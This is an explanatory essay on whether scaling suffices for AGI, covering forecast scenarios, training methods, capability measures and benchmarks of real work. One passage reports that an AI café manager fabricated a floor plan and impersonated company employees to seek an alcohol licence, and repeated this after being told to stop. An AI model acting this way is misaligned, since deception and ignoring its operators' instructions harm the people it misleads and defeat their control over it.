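# What the scaling debate implies for AGI timelines and how predictable they are

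## The question, the measures and the three scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and even people who think they will succeed disagree about what it will take. Some expect scaling to be enough, which means putting more computing power and data into present methods. Others think present methods lack something that scaling can't supply. They think AGI requires a new paradigm, meaning a change in how AI systems learn or in their design that can't be achieved by enlarging or tuning the current method. A third group expects AGI to come mostly from scaling, but with a few new ideas as well.

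The scaling debate is a disagreement about method, but people commonly use it to judge when AGI will arrive and how predictable its arrival will be. People who trust scaling tend to expect AGI soon and on a foreseeable schedule, while sceptics tend to expect it late and without warning. Whether the method settles either question depends partly on what developers do when they scale a model and on what they measure.

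### How developers make a language model

The scaling debate is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is an artificial neural network, made up of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in connected layers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. The training program compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since text that a model predicts well takes little space to store. Pachocki regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

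Scaling pretraining means training models with more parameters on more text, which requires more computing power, or compute. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the compute developers use to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep learning era. This growth was the largest single reason GPT-4 was so much better than GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs.

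A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, at first mainly on human ratings of its answers. Since 2024 the more important part of this further training has been reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning for a problem, such as a mathematical puzzle, and if its answer is right, the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. According to 80,000 Hours, this did not seem to work before 2023 because a model that makes a mistake every few steps rarely reaches a right answer that can be rewarded. Then base models became reliable enough. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI applied RL to its GPT-4o base model, and the resulting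 model, o1, scored 70%, about level with people who hold PhDs in the relevant fields. Developers scale this stage by supplying more problems and running more attempts at them. RL has gone from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half, so from now on RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

A model can also use more compute when it answers a question. When OpenAI let o1 think for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. Another method is to ask a model the same question a thousand times and take the most common answer. A developer pays for training once, but this kind of scaling costs money on every question.

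Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory and tools, so that it can make a plan, act, look at the result and revise the plan. An agent's errors compound over many steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will finish a twenty-step task on about 12% of tries. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish on about 82%. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore look like a new ability, which is one reason smooth improvement does not by itself make abilities foreseeable.

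### The measures

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has been through pretraining only, predicts text it has never seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, making it as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Loss depends on the text, so models must be compared on the same sample. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, could compare 13 OpenAI models because the company had tested all of them on the same held-out portion of its own code. Loss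 describes the base model and gives no direct information about which jobs a finished model can do.

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic progress in one number. If a better algorithm reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, the developer has gained as much as by tripling its chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Forecasters rely heavily on this quantity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, date the automation of coding by estimating how much effective compute it would require. But they concede that "the same ability" has no meaning until someone chooses a score for ability, so the threefold figure is only as reliable as that score. They also increasingly doubt that a single number for training compute determines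 what a model can do. That doubt seems fair, since developers now have to split the same chips between pretraining and RL.

One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the statistics for a companion mathematics index on a comparable scale. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting these values to all the results at once places every model on one scale, which Epoch AI then adjusts so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead treat the ECI as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in compute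 adds the same number of points. In August 2026 they put the frontier at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

METR's measure, the time horizon, is easier to picture. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds out how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours by that standard, but managed only about three hours if they had to succeed 80% of the time. As Epoch AI cautions, both the ECI and the time horizon draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and RL therefore works best. They therefore provide little evidence about whether AI will stall on work that is hard to grade.

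### The common mapping from method to date

Forecasts based on the scaling debate usually have three scenarios. If scaling suffices, AGI is 5 to 10 years off and progress towards it is predictable. If scaling needs a few new ideas, the range is 5 to 15 years and progress is partly predictable. If AGI needs a new paradigm, it is 10 to 30 years away or more, and nobody can say when the breakthrough will come. Longterm Wiki's *Is Scaling All You Need?*, a survey of the debate in 2024 and 2025, gives timelines of 5 to over 30 years, depending on the paradigm. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an earlier and looser version in *Will scaling work?*, with AI that can automate most cognitive labour arriving by 2040 or much sooner if scaling keeps working, and much later if it does not. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander reports the popular form of the third scenario,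 which is that LLMs can never be AGI, so a new paradigm is necessary, so AGI is too distant to worry about. He disagrees that needing a new paradigm makes AGI so distant.

He is right at least that the mapping needs an argument, and in fact it contains two inferences that each need one. The first is from method to date. Suppose that scaling suffices, and that AGI requires a thousand times the effective compute of today's best model. At twelvefold growth a year, that takes just under three years. If AGI requires a billion times today's effective compute, it takes a little over eight years, or nearly nineteen if growth drops to threefold a year. These are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that even if scaling suffices, the date depends on how much effective compute AGI requires and how fast effective compute grows.

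The second inference, from method to predictability, can fail even if the first holds. Developers might know exactly how fast their models' loss will fall but have no idea how low it must be for a model to run a company. If new paradigms have arrived at a steady rate in the past, developers might also know fairly well the span of years in which the next one will arrive, but not when within that span. "Predictable" is also incomplete without specifying what is being predicted, which could be next year's loss, next year's benchmark scores, or the year of AGI.

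The scenarios also lack sharp boundaries, and the arrival of reasoning methods in 2024 could fit any of the three. Alexander lists these methods among the field's landmark discoveries, alongside the transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs rest. 80,000 Hours calls the methods a new paradigm but also counts them among a series of drivers that have kept the trend lines steady or made them steeper.

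### Three traps in reading the dates

The ranges overlap. AGI in eight years would fit both the scaling scenario and the middle one, and AGI in exactly ten years would fit all three. So a predicted date isn't enough to tell which method the forecaster believes in, and AGI's actual arrival date wouldn't be enough to tell which camp had been right.

They also have no fixed starting point. "In 5 years" meant 2029 to someone who wrote it in 2024, and people who repeat the phrase today have moved the forecast back without noticing. Longterm Wiki last updated its page in January 2026, but the evidence in it comes from the two years before, so even a careful reader has a choice of calendars:

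| Scenario | Usual range | Counted from 2024 | Counted from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 5 to 10 years | 2029 to 2034 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Scaling plus a few new ideas | 5 to 15 years | 2029 to 2039 | 2031 to 2041 |
| New paradigm | 10 to 30 years or more | 2034 to 2054 or later | 2036 to 2056 or later |

In December 2026, the start of the first two ranges was little more than two years away on the older count. Some current forecasts fall outside the table. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, earlier than any of the three branches allows.

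The last trap is the milestone. "AGI" covers several, and the careful forecasters name theirs:

- An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading lab would give up its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a similar test for research: a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
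- The AGI of Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. It must also be on sale, and cost no more than five times what the human labour costs.

The first three come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. OpenAI's own definition, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, requires a highly autonomous system that beats humans "at most economically valuable work". This is a lower bar than TED-AI in one respect (most, not virtually all) and perhaps a higher one in another, since much valuable work is physical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds that some people use "timelines" to mean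 the time until the first large effect on the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, rather than the time until AI reaches some capability.

Changing the milestone changes the forecast date even when nothing else changes. At the start of 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median date of early 2032 for the Automated Coder (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and January 2035 for TED-AI (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). The same person, with the same evidence, gave dates about three years apart, a gap more than half the width of the scaling scenario's range. Forecasters also disagree about the distance between milestones. Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) observes that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from a superhuman AI researcher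 to TED-AI, because they expect progress to wait on data from fields outside AI research. Treating the two as one milestone would assume an answer to that dispute.

Forecasts also differ in their assumptions. An all-things-considered forecast is someone's estimate of what will happen, after adjusting for whatever a model leaves out. A conditional forecast gives a date that applies only if some assumption holds. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050 for AGI on the condition that it arrives before 2100, and put the chance of that at 80%. The year by which they think AGI is as likely as not is therefore later than 2050, roughly when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). They gave a conditional probability of 75% by 2065, so that year falls between 2050 and 2065.

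Many technical forecasts are also conditional on nobody slowing AI down on purpose. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* bases its slow scenario on the simple scaling of data and model size petering out, and excludes war and a deliberate pause. The AI Futures Project admitted in its August 2026 update that it had been unclear about this condition, because its documents implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. It has since made all its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, including those it labels all-things-considered. Mowshowitz notes that timelines lengthen if laboratories or governments hold development back. AGI would then come later than in the scaling scenario, even if scaling was sufficient to reach it.

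## What a new paradigm would be, and what current systems are said to lack

People who say that AGI needs a new paradigm seldom say how new it would have to be. They could mean one more stage of training, which a laboratory might add in a few months, or a machine that learns without neural networks. The difference affects how soon AGI could arrive, because a laboratory that adds a training stage keeps its data, software and trained models, while one that gives up deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) keeps little besides its chips.

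### How deep the change would go

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, Scott Alexander asks what the most recent common ancestor of LLMs and AGI will be. He lists the discoveries that led to today's chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. Any two of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor because their developers took all of these steps. If AGI branches off after 2024, developers already have nearly everything they need, but if it branches off before 2010, they have spent more than fifteen years on work that doesn't lead to it.

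The possible changes fall at roughly four depths:

| Depth of the change | What developers would replace | What they would keep | Where AGI branches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new training stage | The way they train a base model further | The base model and how they make it | 2022 or later |
| A new architecture | The internal design of the network | Text prediction as the main source of knowledge | Just before the transformer |
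| A replacement for language models within deep learning | What the network predicts, and from what data | Deep networks and the methods for training them | Between 2010 and 2017 |
| A replacement for deep learning | The way the system learns | Chips, and perhaps neural networks as one component | Before 2010 |

Alexander's list puts the transformer and the LLM on one line, but either can exist without the other. Researchers built language models with older neural networks before 2017, and they now also use transformers for images and proteins. A laboratory could therefore replace the transformer and still build language models. That would be a much smaller change than giving up text as the main source of a model's knowledge.

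The steps also look less distinct to people who follow the research week by week, because they see the small improvements that an outsider would take for a single new paradigm. The transformer's central mechanism, for example, is attention, which lets a network weigh up all the words it has read so far. Machine translation systems had already used attention for about three years before the transformer appeared, even though the transformer seems like a leap in hindsight.

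Alexander guesses that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one and is generally intelligent. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on computer hardware. The brain is proof that a neural network can be generally intelligent, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of system, and artificial neurons only loosely resemble real ones.

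### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, thinks that LLMs learn from the wrong material. Text leaves out much of how the world works, and animals learn how objects behave by watching and acting. LeCun wants AI to have a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change and how it would change if the system acted differently. The system could then plan by comparing the predicted outcomes. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to build such systems. Alexander interprets LeCun as thinking that the first AGIs may well come from deep learning, but not from LLMs.

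Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposes a deeper change. He expects AGI to combine deep learning with another approach, and has long argued that this should be symbolic software, which works on explicit facts and rules. He would keep neural networks, so his position falls between the last two rows of the table.

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC series of tests, objects to the way people measure intelligence. In 2019 he proposed defining it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a system with a thousand skills might still not be very intelligent if it needed a lot of data to learn each one. The latest test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, applies this idea. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, people designed each of its environments by hand and left out the cultural knowledge that models normally rely on. The test-taker gets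 no instructions and has to explore, guess the rules from sparse feedback, recover from wrong guesses and carry what it has learned from one level to the next.

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, estimates how much more practice AI needs than humans to learn a skill. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after imitating recorded human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who reached that level at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth would have played for only about 23 years, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much playing time. Bouchard argues that developers can't make up the difference with more data, because for many skills the data doesn't exist. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or business negotiations, for example. Where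 circumstances keep changing, old data also stops being useful before there is enough of it.

The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, whereas a person comes to the game already knowing what a soldier, a wall and an ambush are. A pretrained LLM also starts a new task with a great deal of knowledge, and it can often learn the task from a few examples in its instructions. But it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that LLMs lack what he calls continual learning. Human employees, he said, become valuable by absorbing feedback and context over months, while an LLM has the same parameters after six months of work as on its first day.

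Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made a related argument the same year. Anyone who builds a company or a large piece of software accumulates a lot of connected knowledge about that project. None of it is on the internet, so an LLM must hold it all in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. Byrnes expects LLMs of any size to struggle more as a job requires more of this knowledge. He thinks AGI will come from a learning algorithm closer to the brain's.

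Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, told Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was beginning, because models generalise far worse than people do. He later added that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing. Forecasts that allow only for "scaling has hit a wall" or "scaling is enough" leave out this view.

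The abilities that current systems are said to lack overlap more than their names suggest. ARC Prize describes inferring an environment's rules as building a world model, and carrying lessons from level to level as continual learning, so one short game requires the abilities that LeCun, Patel and Chollet each emphasise. These may be different names for a single gap. But there may be several gaps, because remembering the last level of a game is much easier than learning a job over six months, and a system that can do the first might not be able to do the second.

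People who expect present methods to suffice usually concede these weaknesses but consider them matters of degree. They argue that models have become better at staying on track through long tasks, and that training on a wide enough variety of tasks should give a model general skill at long projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees "no clear bottlenecks in the way" of AI that can take over its own development, though he allows that one might appear. Sceptics reply that reasoning models should by now have found a compact way of reasoning that works at any length. Instead, they say, each model copes up to a certain length, and the next one needs more training to go further.

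In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey of opinion on scaling, covering 475 people, most of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". A respondent who thought AI needed only a better memory could have given the same answer as one who wanted to abandon neural networks, although journalists often cite the figure as a verdict against scaling. The respondents also answered before AI agents became useful, so the survey is poor evidence of what researchers think now.

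The ambiguity in that question affects much of the debate about scaling. Imagine that in 2029 a company sells an AI that can do most office work. It is a transformer pretrained on text and video, with a new stage of training that updates its parameters every night with what it learned that day. An enthusiast for scaling would call it a large LLM with a good memory. Patel could say that continual learning had been the missing piece, and LeCun could point to the training on video as support for his view. A similar disagreement arose once chatbots could run computer code in the middle of an answer. Marcus argued that they had become hybrid systems and that he had been right, while nearly everyone else went on calling them LLMs. The reasoning models of 2024 are hard to classify for the same reason.

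Some of the disagreement is about facts, however, and would remain even if everyone used the same terms. It concerns whether models learn more efficiently as they grow, and whether the skills they acquire on tasks with checkable answers carry over to other work. If those skills don't carry over, developers will have to find another way to train models for that work.

### Why code and mathematics came first

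Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. For code, a program can run the model's work against tests. For mathematics, it can compare the answer with the known one or run the proof through a proof checker. No person has to grade the work, so developers can run enormous numbers of attempts. If each attempt takes five minutes, a thousand copies of a model will make 288,000 attempts in a day. But a shopkeeper's decision about what to stock might take three months to affect the accounts, and by then the weather, the rent and luck will have affected them too.

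In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July, Wiblin calls this difference feedback density. He reports that METR and many others consider it the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest. A chief executive's job has very little of it, because the results of a decision take months or years to emerge, and even then it may be impossible to tell whether the decision was right.

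Developers can replace an automatic check with a human judge or a second model. But human judges are slow and expensive, and a model trained on any judge's ratings will learn the judge's mistakes as well as the judge's standards. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog concludes that models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can verify the answer by experiment or proof. It adds that making advanced AI safe involves many such tasks.

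AI companies also have a financial incentive to focus on coding. Programmers earn a lot, so the market for AI that can program is large, and the companies badly want to automate their own research. Wiblin thinks they have put more effort into coding than into any other skill. So if a model is bad at running a shop, for example, that may be because present methods can't teach it to, or because nobody has tried very hard.

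One of the main disagreements among forecasters is therefore how far the gains from RL spread beyond checkable tasks. If they spread widely, more RL on code and mathematics might be enough to bring models up to human level at management or research strategy. If they hardly spread, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a small business. According to Wiblin, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release outsiders still have almost no idea which is true. The companies may know from their own experiments, but they haven't published the answer. Outsiders can't work it out from ordinary releases, because a new release usually combines a better base model, more RL and perhaps some direct practice at office work, and any of these could explain why it is better at office work.

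### How models do at open-ended work

METR tested both kinds of task in its capability update of November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Gains were still exponential on tasks with checkable answers, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. On one such task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Yet METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". The models have clearly improved, though a design can evidently clear the bar without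 being one that METR would want to use.

Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) used one such test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), when it evaluated Opus 5.5 in September. Each item pairs a text that takes a position with a critique of it. Experts rate how central the point under attack is, how well the attack succeeds, and whether the critique is correct, clear and free of padding, and then give an overall rating (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026). The topics include decision theory, ethics and AI safety. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings, or about one and a half ratings per argument, so many items must depend on a single expert's taste. A model with better judgment than the experts would also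 lose marks where it disagreed with them.

The weakness also appears in practical research. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to aim for and which information mattered most. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 but limited the claim to verifiable tasks.

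For jobs outside AI research, Wiblin reviews a series of tests that get progressively closer to real work, with results as of July 2026. The tidiest is OpenAI's GDPval. Experienced people in 44 professions, from estate agents to financial advisers, wrote well-specified computer tasks from their own fields, and graders compared a model's answer with a professional's. In September 2025 human graders judged the best models' answers better about 40% of the time. By July 2026 AI graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Human graders might be less impressed by the models' work, but Wiblin still believes the improvement is real, because AI graders had preferred the human answers less than a year earlier. The larger weakness is that GDPval consists of separate tasks that someone has already defined, while in many jobs people spend much of the day deciding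 what the task is.

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a whole job. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has to make as much money as it can. In mid-2025 models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. The benchmark's creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000, a figure that models would pass with another year of tenfold growth. That might not mean much, because the winning strategy is to talk suppliers into almost giving their stock away and then sell only high-margin goods such as family-size bags of Doritos. Some recent models have also scored worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. But the models also fail to step back and work out how to win the game, and that does seem relevant to real jobs.

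The AA-Briefcase benchmark tests models on a month's work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. The model has to sort through thousands of messy files and satisfy people who want different things. The leading model, Fable, met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks. Small failings compound under this all-or-nothing scoring. A model that met each of twenty independent requirements 84% of the time would score about 3%, and a modest improvement in that rate could raise the score sharply. Human professionals miss requirements too, so a human score would make the figure easier to interpret.

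The most realistic tests are two real businesses that the company Andon Labs has put under AI management. In Stockholm, an AI called Mona runs a café. It hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack, and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no way to cook them. The café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In San Francisco, a Claude-based manager called Luna runs a shop. It is fairly good at daily operations but does almost no long-term strategic planning. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent.

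With only two businesses and no human-run equivalents to compare them with, we can't tell how much of the loss was the AI's fault. Most new cafés fail, and a human manager would have paid the same rent in San Francisco. The kinds of mistakes the AI made are better evidence of its abilities than the businesses' balances. Few human managers would forge an application twice, though most AI systems from a year or two earlier couldn't have opened a café at all. Wiblin sees the same progress in the AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real tasks such as raising money for charity and organising events. In earlier years the models lost track of what they were doing. Now their main problem is spending too long planning, but they have raised $2,000 and drawn 23 people to an event in a park.

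Internal data from AI companies also point to a gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs at real work inside those companies with the time horizons implied by the same models' ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Some of the difference may come from his method, because he converted the horizons from ECI scores rather than using ones METR measured. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. One likely reason is that METR's times come from people who were new to each piece of software. Wiblin suggests that someone who worked on it every day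 might sometimes need only a tenth as long, so a task that METR counts as ten hours could take an employee one hour.

Models have improved on most of these tests within a year or so, which counts against the idea that present methods can't do messy work. It is harder to tell whether performance on messy work is catching up with performance on code, because nobody has a scale that covers both. Naam's figures suggest the gap is widening, while the tenfold rise on Vending-Bench 2 suggests that performance on messy tasks is at least improving. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

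### Useful agents and new mathematics

The critics' record over the past year is mixed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In between, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and tens of thousands of programmers found they could let it work alone on a substantial project. Wiblin recalls people in the industry saying that autumn, often on Patel's podcast, that AI needed a hundredfold gain in reliability, continual learning, or a way of growing up as animals do before it could do significant jobs. As far as he can tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or world models when the useful agents arrived. Developers had used more data, more computing power and more RL, and the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough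 that programmers could hand over a well-specified task more quickly than they could do it themselves.

This is good evidence that AI can do valuable work without the missing abilities, but weaker evidence that it can reach AGI without them. Developers may have found ways around the gaps. For example, an agent that keeps notes in a file can consult them the next day. This is a crude substitute for continual learning, but it is enough for many programming jobs. It may not be enough for jobs that people learn mostly by practice. Wiblin himself still thinks AI may lack crucial abilities, such as generalising far beyond the training data, learning from few examples and original insight.

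A recent result in mathematics has changed the argument over whether LLMs can produce original insight. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why LLMs, with nearly all written knowledge to draw on, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics, and it used no mathematical software, so it was not the kind of hybrid Marcus recommends. The model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked, with the help of a technique from a distant branch of mathematics.

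Wiblin was not very impressed, because he had expected AI to be good at mathematics. He said a flash of insight would impress him more than a methodical search. But a methodical search can produce something new, so Bouchard's claim that LLMs can't have new ideas no longer holds. The argument about slow learning is unaffected, because a model can make discoveries in a field after learning from a vast amount of data about it.

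Mathematics is also the field where checking is easiest, so even a long run of great theorems is little evidence about whether a model could manage a café. Wiblin would revise his views substantially if the Andon Labs businesses became profitable and competitive with human managers, because AI would then be close to doing entire jobs. But a profitable café would not show which camp had been right about the method unless the developer also disclosed how it had trained the model.

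## The argument from scaling to short timelines

People who expect AGI soon mostly argue from trends. Developers put more into AI each year, and AI gets measurably better as a result. The argument assumes that these inputs will keep growing, that they will keep improving AI's measured abilities at a known rate, and that some level of those abilities reachable within a few years is enough for AGI. Each assumption has less evidence behind it than the one before.

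*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, argues from the recent growth in time horizons, about tenfold a year, that at least one of three things must be true: models can reach the top of the benchmarks without being AGI, growth will soon slow, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The post predicts that growth will slow, but still gives a median of three years to AGI.

### Whether the inputs keep growing

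The main reason to expect effective compute to keep growing is that it has been growing about twelvefold a year, by the 80,000 Hours estimates. Investors also have a reason to keep paying, since Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The obvious objection is that, as *METR Time Horizons* points out, keeping up the growth in compute after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so it will probably slow around then. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, developers may need many years of small gains in chip and model efficiency to reach it. Some people's forecasts therefore have two peaks. If someone thinks AGI is equally likely to come around 2029 or around 2045, their average date is 2037, even though they don't particularly expect it that year. A range such as "5 to 10 years" doesn't show the two peaks.

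Reinforcement learning (RL) was a cheaper source of growth because, while it used only a small share of training compute, developers could multiply the compute used for it without buying more chips. It now takes more than half, so they can no longer do this, and the post therefore predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. That hadn't happened by November 2026. Either RL could still produce larger gains than its share of compute suggested, or developers had found other improvements.

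According to the post, compute costs also grew no faster during the years of quick progress than before them, so the extra progress required almost no extra spending. That makes progress less dependent on chips than many forecasters had assumed. It also weakens the argument from scaling, because a company can't plan for another idea as good as RL the way it can order chips two years ahead.

### How steady the rate has been

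METR usually takes a task's length to be the geometric mean of the times of the people who complete it. It runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. A curve through the September 2026 figures, about 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80%, reaches 99% only for tasks of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

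In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but about 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

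The growth has been exponential, but its rate has changed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also sees no levelling-off that would justify fitting an S-shaped curve. But it notes that the start of an S-curve looks exponential, so the lack of levelling-off so far is little evidence of when it might begin.

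*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to forecast from the trend even one year ahead. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess, but it comes from a different set of tasks. On the old set, which had become too easy to separate the best models, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

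Several reanalyses in 2026 tested how much the trend depends on METR's methods. METR (2026) reported in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

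The fitted curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than the recent part, because the best models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear for tasks that take months.

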